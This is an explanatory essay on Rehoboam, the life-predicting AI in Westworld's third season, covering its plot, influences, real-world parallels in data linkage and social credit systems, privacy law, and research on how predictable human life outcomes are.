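# Rehoboam: AI prediction and control of human lives in Westworld's third season

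## The third season and the machine at its centre

Rehoboam is the fictional artificial intelligence at the centre of the third season of *Westworld*, a science-fiction series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created for the American network HBO. It forecasts the life of every person on Earth and steers people, mostly without their knowledge, toward the future its maker wants. HBO broadcast the season's eight episodes between 15 March and 3 May 2020.

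The series began in October 2016 in a different setting. Nolan and Joy took their premise from Michael Crichton's 1973 film about an amusement park whose lifelike robots malfunction and attack the visitors. Their version shows events mostly from the point of view of the robots, called "hosts". A company named Delos runs the park. Rich guests may do as they like to the hosts, including murder and rape, and technicians then repair the hosts' bodies and wipe their memories. The wiping is incomplete, and in the first season hosts begin to remember their past lives. According to WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018), this leads to the assassination of the park's creator and an uprising. The second season follows the uprising through the park and ends with Dolores Abernathy, the host who led it, escaping to the mainland with a handful of "pearls", the small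 spheres that hold hosts' minds.

Nolan denied that the move out of the park was, as some viewers thought, an attempt to rescue the show after a second season that many had found difficult. In *Aaron Paul, class war and Common People*, the journalist Kevin Perry quotes him as saying that he and Joy pitched the third season to HBO as they left the room where they had just pitched the pilot.

### The story in outline

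Season three opens three months after the massacre at the park, in Los Angeles in the 2050s. HBO's entry for the Cannes Lions advertising awards (2020) gives the year as 2058, while other accounts say 2053. The city is clean, green and prosperous, and the crew filmed much of it in Singapore. Nolan told an audience at San Diego Comic-Con in July 2019 that his brother, the director Christopher Nolan, used to make him watch *Blade Runner* about once a week, and that he wanted a dystopia unlike that film's dark and crowded one. According to The Playlist's *Jonathan Nolan Explains How ‘Blade Runner’ Influenced ‘Westworld’ Season 3*, he added that a world can be corrupt inside and still look pretty.

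Dolores (Evan Rachel Wood) arrives there looking for whoever controls Rehoboam. The machine belongs to Incite, a data company whose public face is Liam Dempsey Jr. (John Gallagher Jr.), the son of its late co-founder. Liam has no access to the machine, despite his title and money. His father's former partner, Engerraund Serac (Vincent Cassel), who is secretly the richest man alive, does. Caleb Nichols (Aaron Paul) is a former soldier who works on building sites and takes small criminal jobs through an app called Rico. Two more hosts have left the park with aims of their own. Maeve Millay (Thandiwe Newton) wants to get back to her daughter, who survives in a digital refuge for hosts called the Sublime, and Bernard Lowe (Jeffrey Wright) is a fugitive whom the world blames for the massacre.

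Dolores dates Liam under a false identity and learns Serac's name. She has put copies of her mind into other host bodies, including a replica of Charlotte Hale, who runs Delos, and uses them to infiltrate both companies. After a gunfight, Caleb comes to her aid. She shows him Rehoboam's profile of him, which predicts his suicide, and he joins her. Serac recruits Maeve to stop them. Midway through the season, one of Dolores's copies sends everyone on Earth their profile, and riots follow. Caleb then discovers that he was once an outlier, someone Rehoboam could neither predict nor steer, and that Serac's people forcibly treated him to make him predictable. In the last episode, Serac erases Dolores's memories, Maeve turns on Serac, and Caleb, who by then commands Rehoboam, deletes it. Bernard concludes that the machine had only been delaying society's collapse, and enters the Sublime to look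 for a way to rebuild.

### Loops for hosts and loops for people

A host in the park lives in what the staff call a loop. Writers give it a past, dialogue and a daily routine. A guest may disrupt the routine, but technicians reset the host and the routine starts again. Dolores lived this way for decades and expects the people outside to live differently, but their lives differ less than she had thought, if at all. In *Westworld showrunner*, a March 2020 interview with Entertainment Weekly, Nolan says Dolores tells a human that she thought their world would be so different, and finds no difference.

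The loops of the human characters come from Rehoboam. Liam explains its aim to Dolores in the first episode, saying that the world would be a better place if somebody could chart a course for every single person. She answers with what sounds like the company's slogan, "a path for everyone". Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* includes this exchange, along with Caleb's remark that people call it a meritocracy, in which the system picks the right people for the right jobs. The public therefore knows that a sorting system exists, but not that it holds a forecast of each person's whole life and closes off whatever does not fit that forecast.

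The parallel has limits. Mic's *'Westworld' season 3 finally lets us in on what it all means* points out that human guests torture and kill the hosts every day. It also reads the parks as a safety valve, where people with no say over their own lives go to feel what it is like to choose. This reading is ingenious, but it fits Caleb better than the guests, because the guests are rich and the rich do best under Rehoboam's allocations.

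The mechanism of control also differs, which matters more for any comparison with the real world. A host follows its loop because programmers wrote the loop into its mind, whereas Rehoboam controls a typical human character in season three through the person's surroundings, such as which employer replies and which opportunity turns up. The person still chooses freely among the options that are left. This kind of control requires a great deal of information and influence over enough decisions about people's lives, but no brain implants or humanlike robots. Serac also uses drugs and confinement on the outliers, but only where the ordinary methods have failed.

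Whether the human characters had any freedom to lose is a question that Nolan and Joy had already complicated. Late in the second season Delos, which has been trying to copy human minds into host bodies, finds that its copies fail because they are too complicated. People turn out to run on rather little code. At a London screening of that season's finale in June 2018, which Den of Geek's *Westworld* covered, Nolan said that "humans don't have free will" had begun as a science-fiction conceit, and that the more he and Joy read, the more experimental support they found for it. He described experiments in which brain imaging picks up a choice between two buttons about a millisecond before the person is aware of choosing. (The classic experiments, which Benjamin Libet ran in the early 1980s, put the gap nearer a third of a second, and neuroscientists still dispute whether the early activity amounts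 to a decision.)

If people never had free will, it is hard to see what Rehoboam took from them or what Caleb gives back by deleting it. Nolan acknowledged this difficulty when he told Entertainment Weekly that the question was whether technology had engineered free will out of the human race or whether the race had ever had it. The story makes better sense if it is about freedom from other people's control, which even an entirely predictable person can have. A man may eat the same breakfast every day without anyone ordering him to. Dolores objects, on behalf of humans, to somebody else deciding what Caleb may become, and that objection stands whatever neuroscientists discover about free will.

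### Rehoboam as a machine

Rehoboam stands in the lobby of Incite's headquarters, where any visitor can see it. It is a huge dark sphere with patterns of light moving across it. Liam says that his father built it over fifteen years. In a remark that Mic highlights, he also says that its handlers cannot count the thoughts it has per second, then corrects "thoughts" to "strategies". The second word is a fair description of the design, because Rehoboam forecasts in order to pick the intervention that will bring about the outcome its maker prefers. Governments around the world rely on it for public policy.

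The characters call Rehoboam a quantum computer. Den of Geek credits the quantum hardware with letting it follow events as they happen and adjust its probabilities at once. Real quantum computers are expected to bring large gains on certain problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers, but no one has shown such a gain for forecasting human lives. The show uses "quantum" mainly to signal that computing power no longer limits the machine.

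Rehoboam is the latest in a line of builds, after Saul, David and Solomon. Solomon, which Serac's brother Jean-Mi built, still runs at a facility in Mexico. Dolores and Caleb travel there late in the season to ask it for a plan against Serac.

Viewers also see something like the machine's own output. Between scenes, a thin ring appears on a plain background with a place name and a label such as "Divergence" or "Anomaly", and the ring distorts where events have left the expected path. Den of Geek takes these screens to be Rehoboam's internal reports, and lists "Elevated Scrutiny" as another label. Rehoboam's forecast is also its plan, since the machine acts on people to make its predictions come true. A divergence is therefore both a forecasting error and an act of disobedience, even if the person doesn't know there was anything to obey.

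Dolores sets off the alarms from the first episode because the machine has no life story on file for her. Mic compares the escaped hosts to actors with no part in the script. They cause confusion out of proportion to their number. Serac at first thinks Maeve is the main threat to his system, and later realizes it is Dolores.

### Where the idea came from

The names seem to come from the Bible, where Saul, David and Solomon ruled Israel in that order and Rehoboam was Solomon's son. Rehoboam treated the northern tribes so harshly that they rebelled, and he kept only the small kingdom of Judah. Den of Geek raised this reading after the first episodes, and it was a good hint of how the season would end.

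In an interview in April 2020, however, Nolan traced the name to Shalmaneser, the supercomputer in John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), whose name comes from a line of Assyrian kings. The two explanations are compatible. Nolan could have borrowed the habit of naming a computer after an ancient king from Brunner and still taken the king from the Bible, and it can hardly be a coincidence that the four builds follow the biblical succession. The debt to Brunner also goes beyond the name. His novel is set in an overcrowded 2010, where Shalmaneser belongs to General Technics, an American corporation that prospers thanks to the machine. In one of the two main plots, the company arranges to take over the management of a fictional African country, Beninia, to develop it quickly. General Technics closely resembles Incite in being a private firm that undertakes to run a society for that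 society's own good with the help of a very large computer.

A smaller element comes from Crichton's 1973 film. As faults spread through the park, a supervisor tells his colleagues that other computers designed some of the robots and that the staff do not know exactly how the robots work. In the film, this helps explain the breakdown. Rehoboam's handlers do not know exactly how their machine works either, but it does not break down, and they treat their ignorance as a normal part of business. Liam mentions it to Dolores almost as a boast.

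The closest relative is Nolan's earlier series *Person of Interest*, which ran on the American network CBS from 2011 to 2016. In it a reclusive programmer, Harold Finch, has built "the Machine" for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It reads all electronic communications and camera feeds to predict terrorism. It also foresees ordinary murders, which the government classes as irrelevant and Finch sets out to prevent. By design, the Machine gives him only a social security number, and he has to find out whether its owner is the victim or the killer. From the third season on the Machine has a rival, Samaritan, which takes direction from the people who run it and removes people it expects to disturb public order before they do so. The two systems once argue through human proxies about whether humanity is better off with free will or with firm guidance.

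Rehoboam is much more like Samaritan than like the Machine. Like Samaritan, it acts before events happen and tries to reshape society as a whole. Finch's Machine showed that prediction could be combined with restraint, because Finch limited what it would reveal to anyone. Season three of *Westworld* has no benign system of that kind in working use. The closest is Solomon, a damaged older build whose advice Dolores wants for a revolution.

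Nolan traces *Person of Interest* to *The Dark Knight* (2008), the Batman film he wrote with his brother. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) describes how the series grew from the film's surveillance system, which Batman uses to hunt the Joker through the city's mobile phones. Nolan already understood that only neural networks could process so much data, but the film had no room to explain this. For the series he consulted people in the field, including Elon Musk and the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. All three stories end with someone destroying the machine. In the film, Morgan Freeman's character calls the phone system too much power for one person and destroys it. Finch releases a virus that he knows will take down the Machine along with Samaritan, and Caleb deletes Rehoboam. Denise Thé, who co-wrote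 the *Westworld* finale with Nolan, had also been an executive producer on *Person of Interest*. Nolan clearly distrusts such machines, but he acknowledges that switching them off has drawbacks. Before the Machine shuts down, it shows Finch its prediction of how the world would have gone without it.

### What Nolan and Joy said they were doing

In May 2018, during the second season's run, WBUR asked the two whether artificial intelligence would develop as it does in *Westworld*. "No, not at all," Nolan answered. He called the series a flight of fancy and a parable, and said that real AI looked more like voice assistants, narrow AI that sifts through data, and the algorithms of social media. Fourteen months later, at Comic-Con, he promised a season that would "discard the idea of metaphor". The show's subject had changed to the sifting of data, which he had described in 2018 as the way AI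 was really developing.

Nolan called this "algorithmic determinism" and used Netflix as his example. The service tracks what a person watches and uses that to decide what they will want next. He asked the Comic-Con audience to imagine the same process applied to every part of a person's life. Winter Is Coming's *Westworld season 3 explores the future of our “algorithmically determined world”* (2020) describes the idea as companies trying to take the randomness out of life by guiding people along paths that suit their wants, at the risk of isolating them. Entertainment Weekly suggested that the early seasons had been about people caught in their own habits, and that the new one was about technology that predicts and shapes those habits. Nolan agreed and called it a feedback loop. A person's past choices determine what the system offers, those offers determine the next choices, and the range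 of options narrows each time.

Nolan contrasted this with his childhood, when there were four broadcast networks. The broadcasters decided what everyone saw, but viewers kept running into things that nobody had selected for them personally. People who quote the interview tend to leave out a concession he made. He thought the public was not terrified of recommendation systems because, at that point, "they really don't work", since nobody watched only what the platform suggested or bought only what the advertisements showed. His warning was about what such systems would do once they became good, and the season depicts them after thirty more years of improvement.

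Nolan also spoke of a technological elite whose products shape political opinion and friendship as well as work, and said "the means of production" had become almost too quaint a phrase for what they own. He told Perry that Dolores is somewhat surprised to find an underclass in the human world, and that this was why her big fight in the first episode is set to Pulp's "Common People", a song about dating across class lines. Newton told Perry that she had always seen the hosts as the dispossessed. Gizmodo's io9 article *Westworld's Creators Preview What to Expect in the Third Season* reports the creators' view that people's lives are not so different from hosts' lives, and similarly compares a host to a worker under late capitalism.

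In a feature that HBO released after the first episode, quoted by Den of Geek, Joy said that social media, location tracking, phone calls and emails already leave a digital trail for each person. She also wanted the season "to be hopeful", Josh Weiss reports in *Westworld S3 aims to paint 'more sympathetic' portrait of humanity, says co-creator*. The hope comes largely from Caleb, who helps a wounded stranger at some risk to himself and so gives Dolores a reason to think better of people. Thé told TheWrap, in *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan*, that Dolores fights her way out to take the human world for herself, finds the humans enslaved, and decides to free them.

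HBO advertised Incite as if it were a real company. Hypebeast (2019) reported on the first teaser in November of that year. It was a one-minute commercial in which Liam Dempsey Sr. offers help with problems ranging from the climate to a client's career, and it premiered at a *WIRED* panel on the future of data. In January 2020 HBO held an Incite dinner for journalists and social media personalities during the CES technology fair in Las Vegas. The invitation asked for their Facebook, Instagram and Twitter accounts and for a signature on a "Waiver Forever". The reporter behind GamesBeat's *The DeanBeat* (2020) filled it in and attended. An actress at his table brought up his mother's health, which he had posted about, and another guest recognised the wine from his own wedding. The company had chosen everyone's food in advance, and the hostess asked from the stage whether it wasn't surprisingly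 nice to give up that little freedom. HBO's Steven Cardwell told the reporter that Incite's fictional product was a "strategy engine" that removed the need for choice by using data already available about a person. The actors had memorised more than 600 pages of script for the evening, and most of their material came from what the guests had put online.

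## Incite's data: everyone's records in one system

The actors at HBO's dinner worked mostly from what their guests had posted online. In the series, Incite starts with much more data, most of it private. According to SlashFilm's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*, Dolores tells Caleb in the third episode that the company fed its machine everyone's raw data before there were privacy laws. The Ringer (2020) quotes her list: "Every purchase, job search, doctor visit, romantic choice, call, text". She says the records together make up a mirror world of the real one.

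To prove it, she takes Caleb for breakfast at the diner where he eats on the same day every year and orders his usual meal, down to the number of cherries in the milkshake. Then she shows him a transcript of a conversation he had there with a waitress when he was eight, on the day his mother abandoned him. The number of cherries could come from a till receipt, but a microphone must have picked up the conversation, and somebody the series doesn't identify must have kept the recording into Caleb's adult life.

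The profiles that Dolores later releases to the world suggest that Incite holds still more data. Jaworski, in *‘Westworld’ pulls back the curtain on one of its most mysterious characters*, lists what people find in them: judgments of their own and their relatives' character, whether they may marry or have children, what others think of them, and how and when they will probably die. One subway passenger learns that his colleagues consider him "loud" and "flaky", according to The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on ‘Westworld’?* (2020). Incite presumably got that from the colleagues' messages or calls. It may also collect data as a mobile carrier, since Caleb's phone shows Incite as his. Sarah Zarmsky, in *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium*, connects this detail to the real American carriers that sold their customers' location data.

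Liam Dempsey Sr. supplied the data because he wanted to get richer. He gave Serac and Jean-Mi money and, in Jaworski's account, access to "yottabytes of data". One yottabyte is 10^24 bytes, or about 100 terabytes for each of ten billion people, enough to store some 25 years of continuous low-quality video of each person. Dempsey scoffed at the Solomon build because it had only predicted the past, and he nearly ended the project. The brothers then showed him how to make a fortune with it, and he took the profits for a decade before growing curious about how the machine worked. Serac used the records to run the world. For a comparison with real institutions, this change of purpose matters more than the quantity of data. Tax offices and mail providers also hold records that people gave them for one purpose and that somebody may later want to use for another.

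Incite does not have the files that Delos holds on every guest who visited its parks. Serac secretly buys up Delos stock while the original Charlotte Hale offers to pass him the files.

### China's social credit system

No government is known to keep a file like Caleb's on every citizen, but many people believe China comes close. Discussing the diner episode with Elderkin for Gizmodo, the technology reporter Shoshana Wodinsky compared Caleb's situation to a Chinese system that ranks citizens on their public and online behaviour. She said people with a bad score could lose a job, a train ticket or internet speed.

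China has no such national score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, found that the original plan did not include one. Officials focused on digital files that record whether people and firms obey the law, and they ended most experiments with points or made them voluntary. In *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee calls the score "more bogeyman than reality" and points out that China had pledged to ban the use of AI for social scoring, which the EU's AI Act also prohibits. He thinks critics should worry about other, more invasive surveillance, and not only in China.

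"Social credit" covers several systems that different agencies run. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, sorts them into blacklists for serious violations of the law, a government register of loans and debts, commercial credit ratings, and schemes that individual cities run.

The blacklists have the harshest effects on individuals. The best known is the courts' list of people who have not complied with a judgment, often by failing to pay a debt. They face limits on travel, jobs and financial services. Beijing Review reports that their number fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade. Courts added 2.457 million entries that year, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million, according to court figures published by Zhitong Finance (2025). China Daily reported in January 2026 that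 the courts work with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation authority, to find defaulters' assets. This pooling of personal records starts from a judgment against a named person, whereas Incite collects records on everyone.

The central government has also tried to restrain officials who punish too freely. The state planning commission's national list of penalties allows 14 kinds of measure, including limits on leaving the country and on schooling (NDRC, *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）》的说明*, 2025). Agencies may not go beyond the list unless a law or a central policy document provides for it, but this exception is large because the party writes the policy documents. Since April 2026, people and firms have had a right to "credit repair". If they correct the fault, agencies must stop publishing and sharing the record (rules reproduced in Wugang Social Credit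 Office, *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知*, 2026). The central bank, which keeps a separate register, also has a one-off policy of deleting overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,420) from it once the borrower has repaid them (Zhou, 2025).

Most of the data concerns companies. By April 2025, the national platform held more than 80.7 billion records on 180 million business entities, or about 450 each, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). The national scoring standard also applies to firms. It combines penalties, blacklist entries, and tax and environmental ratings into one compliance score, which still varies by region (Zumholz, *Comprehensive Score*, 2025). Backer (2026) expects partly automated systems to do much of this assessment.

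The city schemes are closest to the popular image, but Stanford SCCEI counted them in only 19 of about 330 cities. Liu and Rona-Tas studied a northeastern city of a million people, which they call "Meritown", using its 2019 rulebook and fieldwork that lasted until 2022. Every adult there started with 1,000 points. Of the 389 rules, 124 rewarded behaviour and 265 punished it, and neighbourhood staff reported matters as small as how people put out their rubbish. The highest scorers got discounts on heating, while the police monitored the lowest. Two thirds of the offences were already illegal, but officials also used the points against lawful conduct they disliked, such as petitioning the local government. A resident could cancel out the penalty for abusing a family member with 300 hours of volunteering.

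Meritown's officials scored people on what they had already done, made no forecasts, and let people appeal online. Caleb learns why employers turn him down only because Dolores shows him Rehoboam's forecast for him, and he has nobody to appeal to.

As of January 2026, China had not enacted a national social credit law, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026). Cities continue to write their own regulations, such as Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), which was approved in July 2026 and covers both government records and those of credit firms and trade associations. The central government wants less variation, and a March 2025 guideline calls for one unified system covering every type of entity. Experts quoted by Xinhua hope it will break down "data silos".

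### Linking federal records in the United States

In the United States, records were kept separate partly on purpose. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed laws, including the Privacy Act of 1974 and strict rules on tax returns, to stop agencies from sharing personal information freely. In 2025 the second Trump administration began to link records that these laws had kept apart.

The largest case involves SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which agencies have used since 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens who apply for public benefits. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to let states check the citizenship of voters as well. According to the U.S. District Court (2026) that heard the resulting lawsuit, the system was changed to include people who were citizens by birth, draw on Social Security records, and let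 users search for many people at once.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how a SAVE check works. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth, or full or partial Social Security number. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, which searches its files and sends Homeland Security the person's full name, date of birth, full number and citizenship status. The state then receives either a confirmation or a request for more information. If SAVE cannot confirm that the voter is a citizen, the state must ask the voter for proof. This doesn't require a single database like Incite's, because two agencies can keep separate files and still look people up in both as long as they share an identifying number.

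The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, believes the government wants more than citizenship checks. It describes a plan to link databases around Homeland Security so that millions of Americans' personal information could be analysed. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in January 2025, helped with the work. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ordered DOGE and several agencies to stop, finding that they had violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026). By then, states had run tens of millions of voter records through SAVE, which had wrongly flagged some eligible voters, NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported.

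The Supreme Court lifted the block on 25 September by a 6–3 vote while the appeal continues (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*, 2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law under which no official or agency may restrict the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding" any other law. It concluded that this law probably overrides the privacy statutes. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the law restrains officials and agencies but leaves in place the limits Congress wrote into other statutes. The majority called this distinction illusory. If its reading prevails, the 1996 law will open records that Congress had protected separately.

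Tax records have been harder to obtain. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Homeland Security's deportation agency. ICE asked about nearly 1.3 million people, and the IRS returned more than 47,000 matches. On 5 February 2026 Judge Indira Talwani (2026), in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, barred ICE from using the information. Later that month, Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington had refused other immigrant groups' request to halt the agreement. Two days later, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken privacy law in tens of thousands of cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge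 Confirms* (2026).

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the case that failed dealt with the IRS's argument that it would follow the tax code to the letter, while the later rulings dealt with what it actually did. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the same appeals court then upheld a separate order against the sharing. The judges objected that the IRS had used an automated process to review millions of records without looking at individual cases, and warned IRS staff that wilful disclosure could bring criminal penalties.

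Private contractors build some of the software that agencies use to combine records. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has supplied ICE's case-management system since 2014, and in April 2025 ICE gave it a contract worth about $30 million for a new platform called ImmigrationOS. Palantir says its government customers own and control the data, whereas Incite owns Rehoboam itself and governments come to it for answers.

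### Assistants that read a user's mail

Technology companies hold most of the records that governments lack, such as private messages, photographs and searches. In January 2026, Google began letting its assistant Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search together, a feature announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). Users have to turn it on, and they choose which apps to connect. At launch, Google offered it only to paying subscribers in the United States (PPC Land, 2026).

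Woodward's example is a visit to a tyre shop. Gemini looked up the tyre size for his family's minivan, recommended all-weather tyres because it had found road trips in his photos, and read the number plate off a picture. This is useful, but it is also the kind of inference from scattered records that Incite makes about Caleb's milkshake. Gemini gives Woodward his own file, whereas Liam, in the series, puts on a pair of glasses and reads the file of whoever is standing in front of him.

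Google warns that the assistant can draw the wrong conclusion. It might see hundreds of photos from a golf course and infer that the user loves golf, when "you don't love golf, but you love your son". The user can then correct it. Zinner (2026), in *Rehoboam by Accident*, objects that people can only correct conclusions they know about. If the assistant infers that a father prefers to stay at home but doesn't tell him, he may just see fewer suggestions for trips. This is a good objection, though a user who dislikes the suggestions can still ignore them or switch the feature off.

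A person who connects Gmail also shares emails from friends, doctors and former partners, none of whom consented. The waitress in Caleb's transcript hadn't consented either.

### What keeps the files apart

Tax offices, courts, email providers and advertisers together hold nearly everything on Dolores's list, but their records are not combined. Homeland Security cannot use SAVE to look up what a voter bought last week, and Google does not have its users' tax returns unless they have emailed or photographed them. Wodinsky counted more than 7,000 companies whose business is tracking consumers, and said they nearly always want to sell people something. No single owner has both the full set of records and the power over jobs and marriages that would make those records worth having.

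Real files also contain many mistakes. The profiles in *Westworld* never seem to be wrong about a person's past, but in the SAVE case, Social Security records still didn't show that one Louisiana voter had become a citizen. Bad data would make Serac's kind of control difficult, but it wouldn't protect the voter, who would probably have had to prove her citizenship because the agency's record was outdated.

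Neither of these obstacles looks permanent. The Chinese government sees scattered data as a problem to fix, and the American government launched the new SAVE only two months after Trump's order. Better matching will also remove some errors. Keeping records separate therefore depends largely on the law, which has so far protected most of the tax records but, at least for now, not the Social Security records.

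### Incite before a human rights court

Zarmsky, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Essex, assesses Incite under international human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both forbid arbitrary interference with privacy. She argues that using personal data is arbitrary without free and informed consent or another legitimate basis in law, and Incite has neither. Park guests never discuss what Delos records about them, and the riots after the profiles are released suggest that people had no idea what had been collected.

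Zarmsky also finds discrimination, because Rehoboam restricts people according to factors such as social class. Its algorithms assess individuals by patterns in the groups they belong to and treat correlation as cause, so they do not allow for a person choosing differently. She argues that freedom of expression suffers too, because nobody can be anonymous and people who know they are being watched may keep their opinions to themselves. This last argument fits the series least well, since most of the characters do not know how closely Incite watches them and so have no reason to censor themselves. Her argument about the right to develop one's personality freely is stronger, because a person can lose that right without noticing.

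Her case against the company is weaker because the Covenant binds states, not companies. For companies she turns to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which firms should look for and reduce the harm they do, but the principles are not binding law. Caleb would probably have to sue a government for failing to protect him from Incite.

Zarmsky suspects that human rights law no longer exists in the world of the series, or that everyone ignores it. Dolores's remark about the days before privacy laws suggests instead that such laws were passed and Incite kept the data it had already collected. Real privacy laws do not necessarily allow this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, also applies to processing that was already under way when it took effect in 2018.

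Consent may matter less than her analysis suggests. Nobody meaningfully consents to the tax office keeping their records, and the main question in the fight over SAVE was whether a statute allowed the exchange. A government that wanted its own Rehoboam could try to pass a law allowing it.

Serac would argue that he has a legitimate aim, saving humanity from extinction. Zarmsky thinks a court would reject this aim as too vague, but that seems doubtful, because Serac saw Paris destroyed and courts readily accept national security and public safety as aims. He would more likely lose on proportionality. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that British police had a legitimate purpose, fighting crime, in keeping the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. It still ruled against Britain because the police kept them indiscriminately. Incite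 keeps everything about everyone and uses it to judge matters as personal as whether Caleb should marry, and Serac would have to explain why preventing a nuclear war requires this.

Serac would also need a published law setting out, at least roughly, what Rehoboam could do with people's records. He could hardly accept one, because Rehoboam's control depends on people not knowing about it. Within minutes of reading their profiles, the people of Los Angeles stop behaving as it predicted.

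## How well a life can be predicted

Incite collects everyone's records because, in the series, a machine with enough of them can predict how a person's life will go. The profiles include how and when a person will probably die, so a young adult's profile covers decades into the future. Only the outliers, a small minority in the plot, are very hard for Rehoboam to predict.

A reviewer at CBR accepted the show's self-aware hosts and its companies that trade in personal data, but objected to the idea that a machine could predict human lives, because the human brain is "extremely irrational and unpredictable". The reviewer also argued that "typical" and "atypical" are not separate kinds of people, so no machine could divide humanity into a predictable majority and a few exceptions. The second argument is better than the first, because irrational behaviour can be very regular. Someone who puts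 off a tax return every year, for example, is irrational but easy to predict. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to measure how well anyone can predict a life.

### Psychohistory

Britt's review for Inverse, *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, compares Serac with Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Asimov's novels. Seldon uses his science of "psychohistory" to forecast the fall of a galactic empire and to shorten the coming dark age from 30,000 years to about 1,000. Under the rules Britt lists, the population must run to tens of billions, the forecasts cover about three generations, and the people concerned must not know that the science exists. Seldon makes no forecasts about individuals. Serac, with one planet and less than thirty years of work behind him, tries to forecast everybody. He also keeps breaking the secrecy rule, since the outliers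 he locks up learn about the system.

Asimov borrowed the idea from the physics of gases. Nobody can predict where one molecule will go, but the pressure of the whole gas follows a simple law because the irregularities cancel out. People behave similarly in some respects. A statistician can estimate fairly closely how many babies will be born in the Netherlands next year without knowing who the parents will be. But the irregularities don't cancel out when one person has unusual influence. In *Foundation and Empire* (1952), a mutant called the Mule, whom Serac would have called an outlier, can control other people's emotions and conquers the Foundation in a way that Seldon did not foresee.

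### The Fragile Families Challenge

Liam Dempsey Sr. dismissed the Solomon build because it had only predicted the past, and statisticians would agree with him. A model can fit the data used to build it and still fail on new cases. Statisticians usually check for this by holding back some results and testing whether the model can predict them.

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well 160 teams could predict life outcomes, using an American study of thousands of children born in large cities around 2000. The teams received survey data from each child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables, and the results at age 15 for 2,121 families. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15 for other families: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material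 hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether a parent had lost a job, and whether a parent had taken job training.

The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone, added up)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for both eviction and job training, and 0.03 for job loss, according to slides from NICHD, the American child-health institute that helped fund the survey. The results would have looked much better as a percentage of correct answers. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so a model that predicts no evictions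 is right about 94% of the time. The winning models did only modestly better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked.

Six outcomes is a small number, and other parts of life might have been easier to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The chosen models' median gain in R² over a regression with just one variable was 0.01.

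The models did much better at predicting whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These outcomes mostly follow from how things stood years earlier. For income, the one-variable regression did as well as the winning model, and for height, the child's sex and height at nine were enough. The models predicted very little beyond the continuation of existing circumstances. Cantrell and her co-authors used standard methods on a fairly small sample, and they say newer methods might do better.

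### Why the errors persist

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades had turned out far from the best model's prediction. They also split the expected error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

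Here X is everything on record about a person, Y is the outcome, and f is the rule that turns the record into a prediction. The first term on the right is "irreducible error", the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. Even the best possible rule cannot remove it, because it must make the same prediction for all of them. The second term is "learning error", the distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record.

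Data on more people reduces only the learning error. More facts about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but they may increase the learning error, because soon no two people have the same record and the model has no matching cases to learn from. Even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

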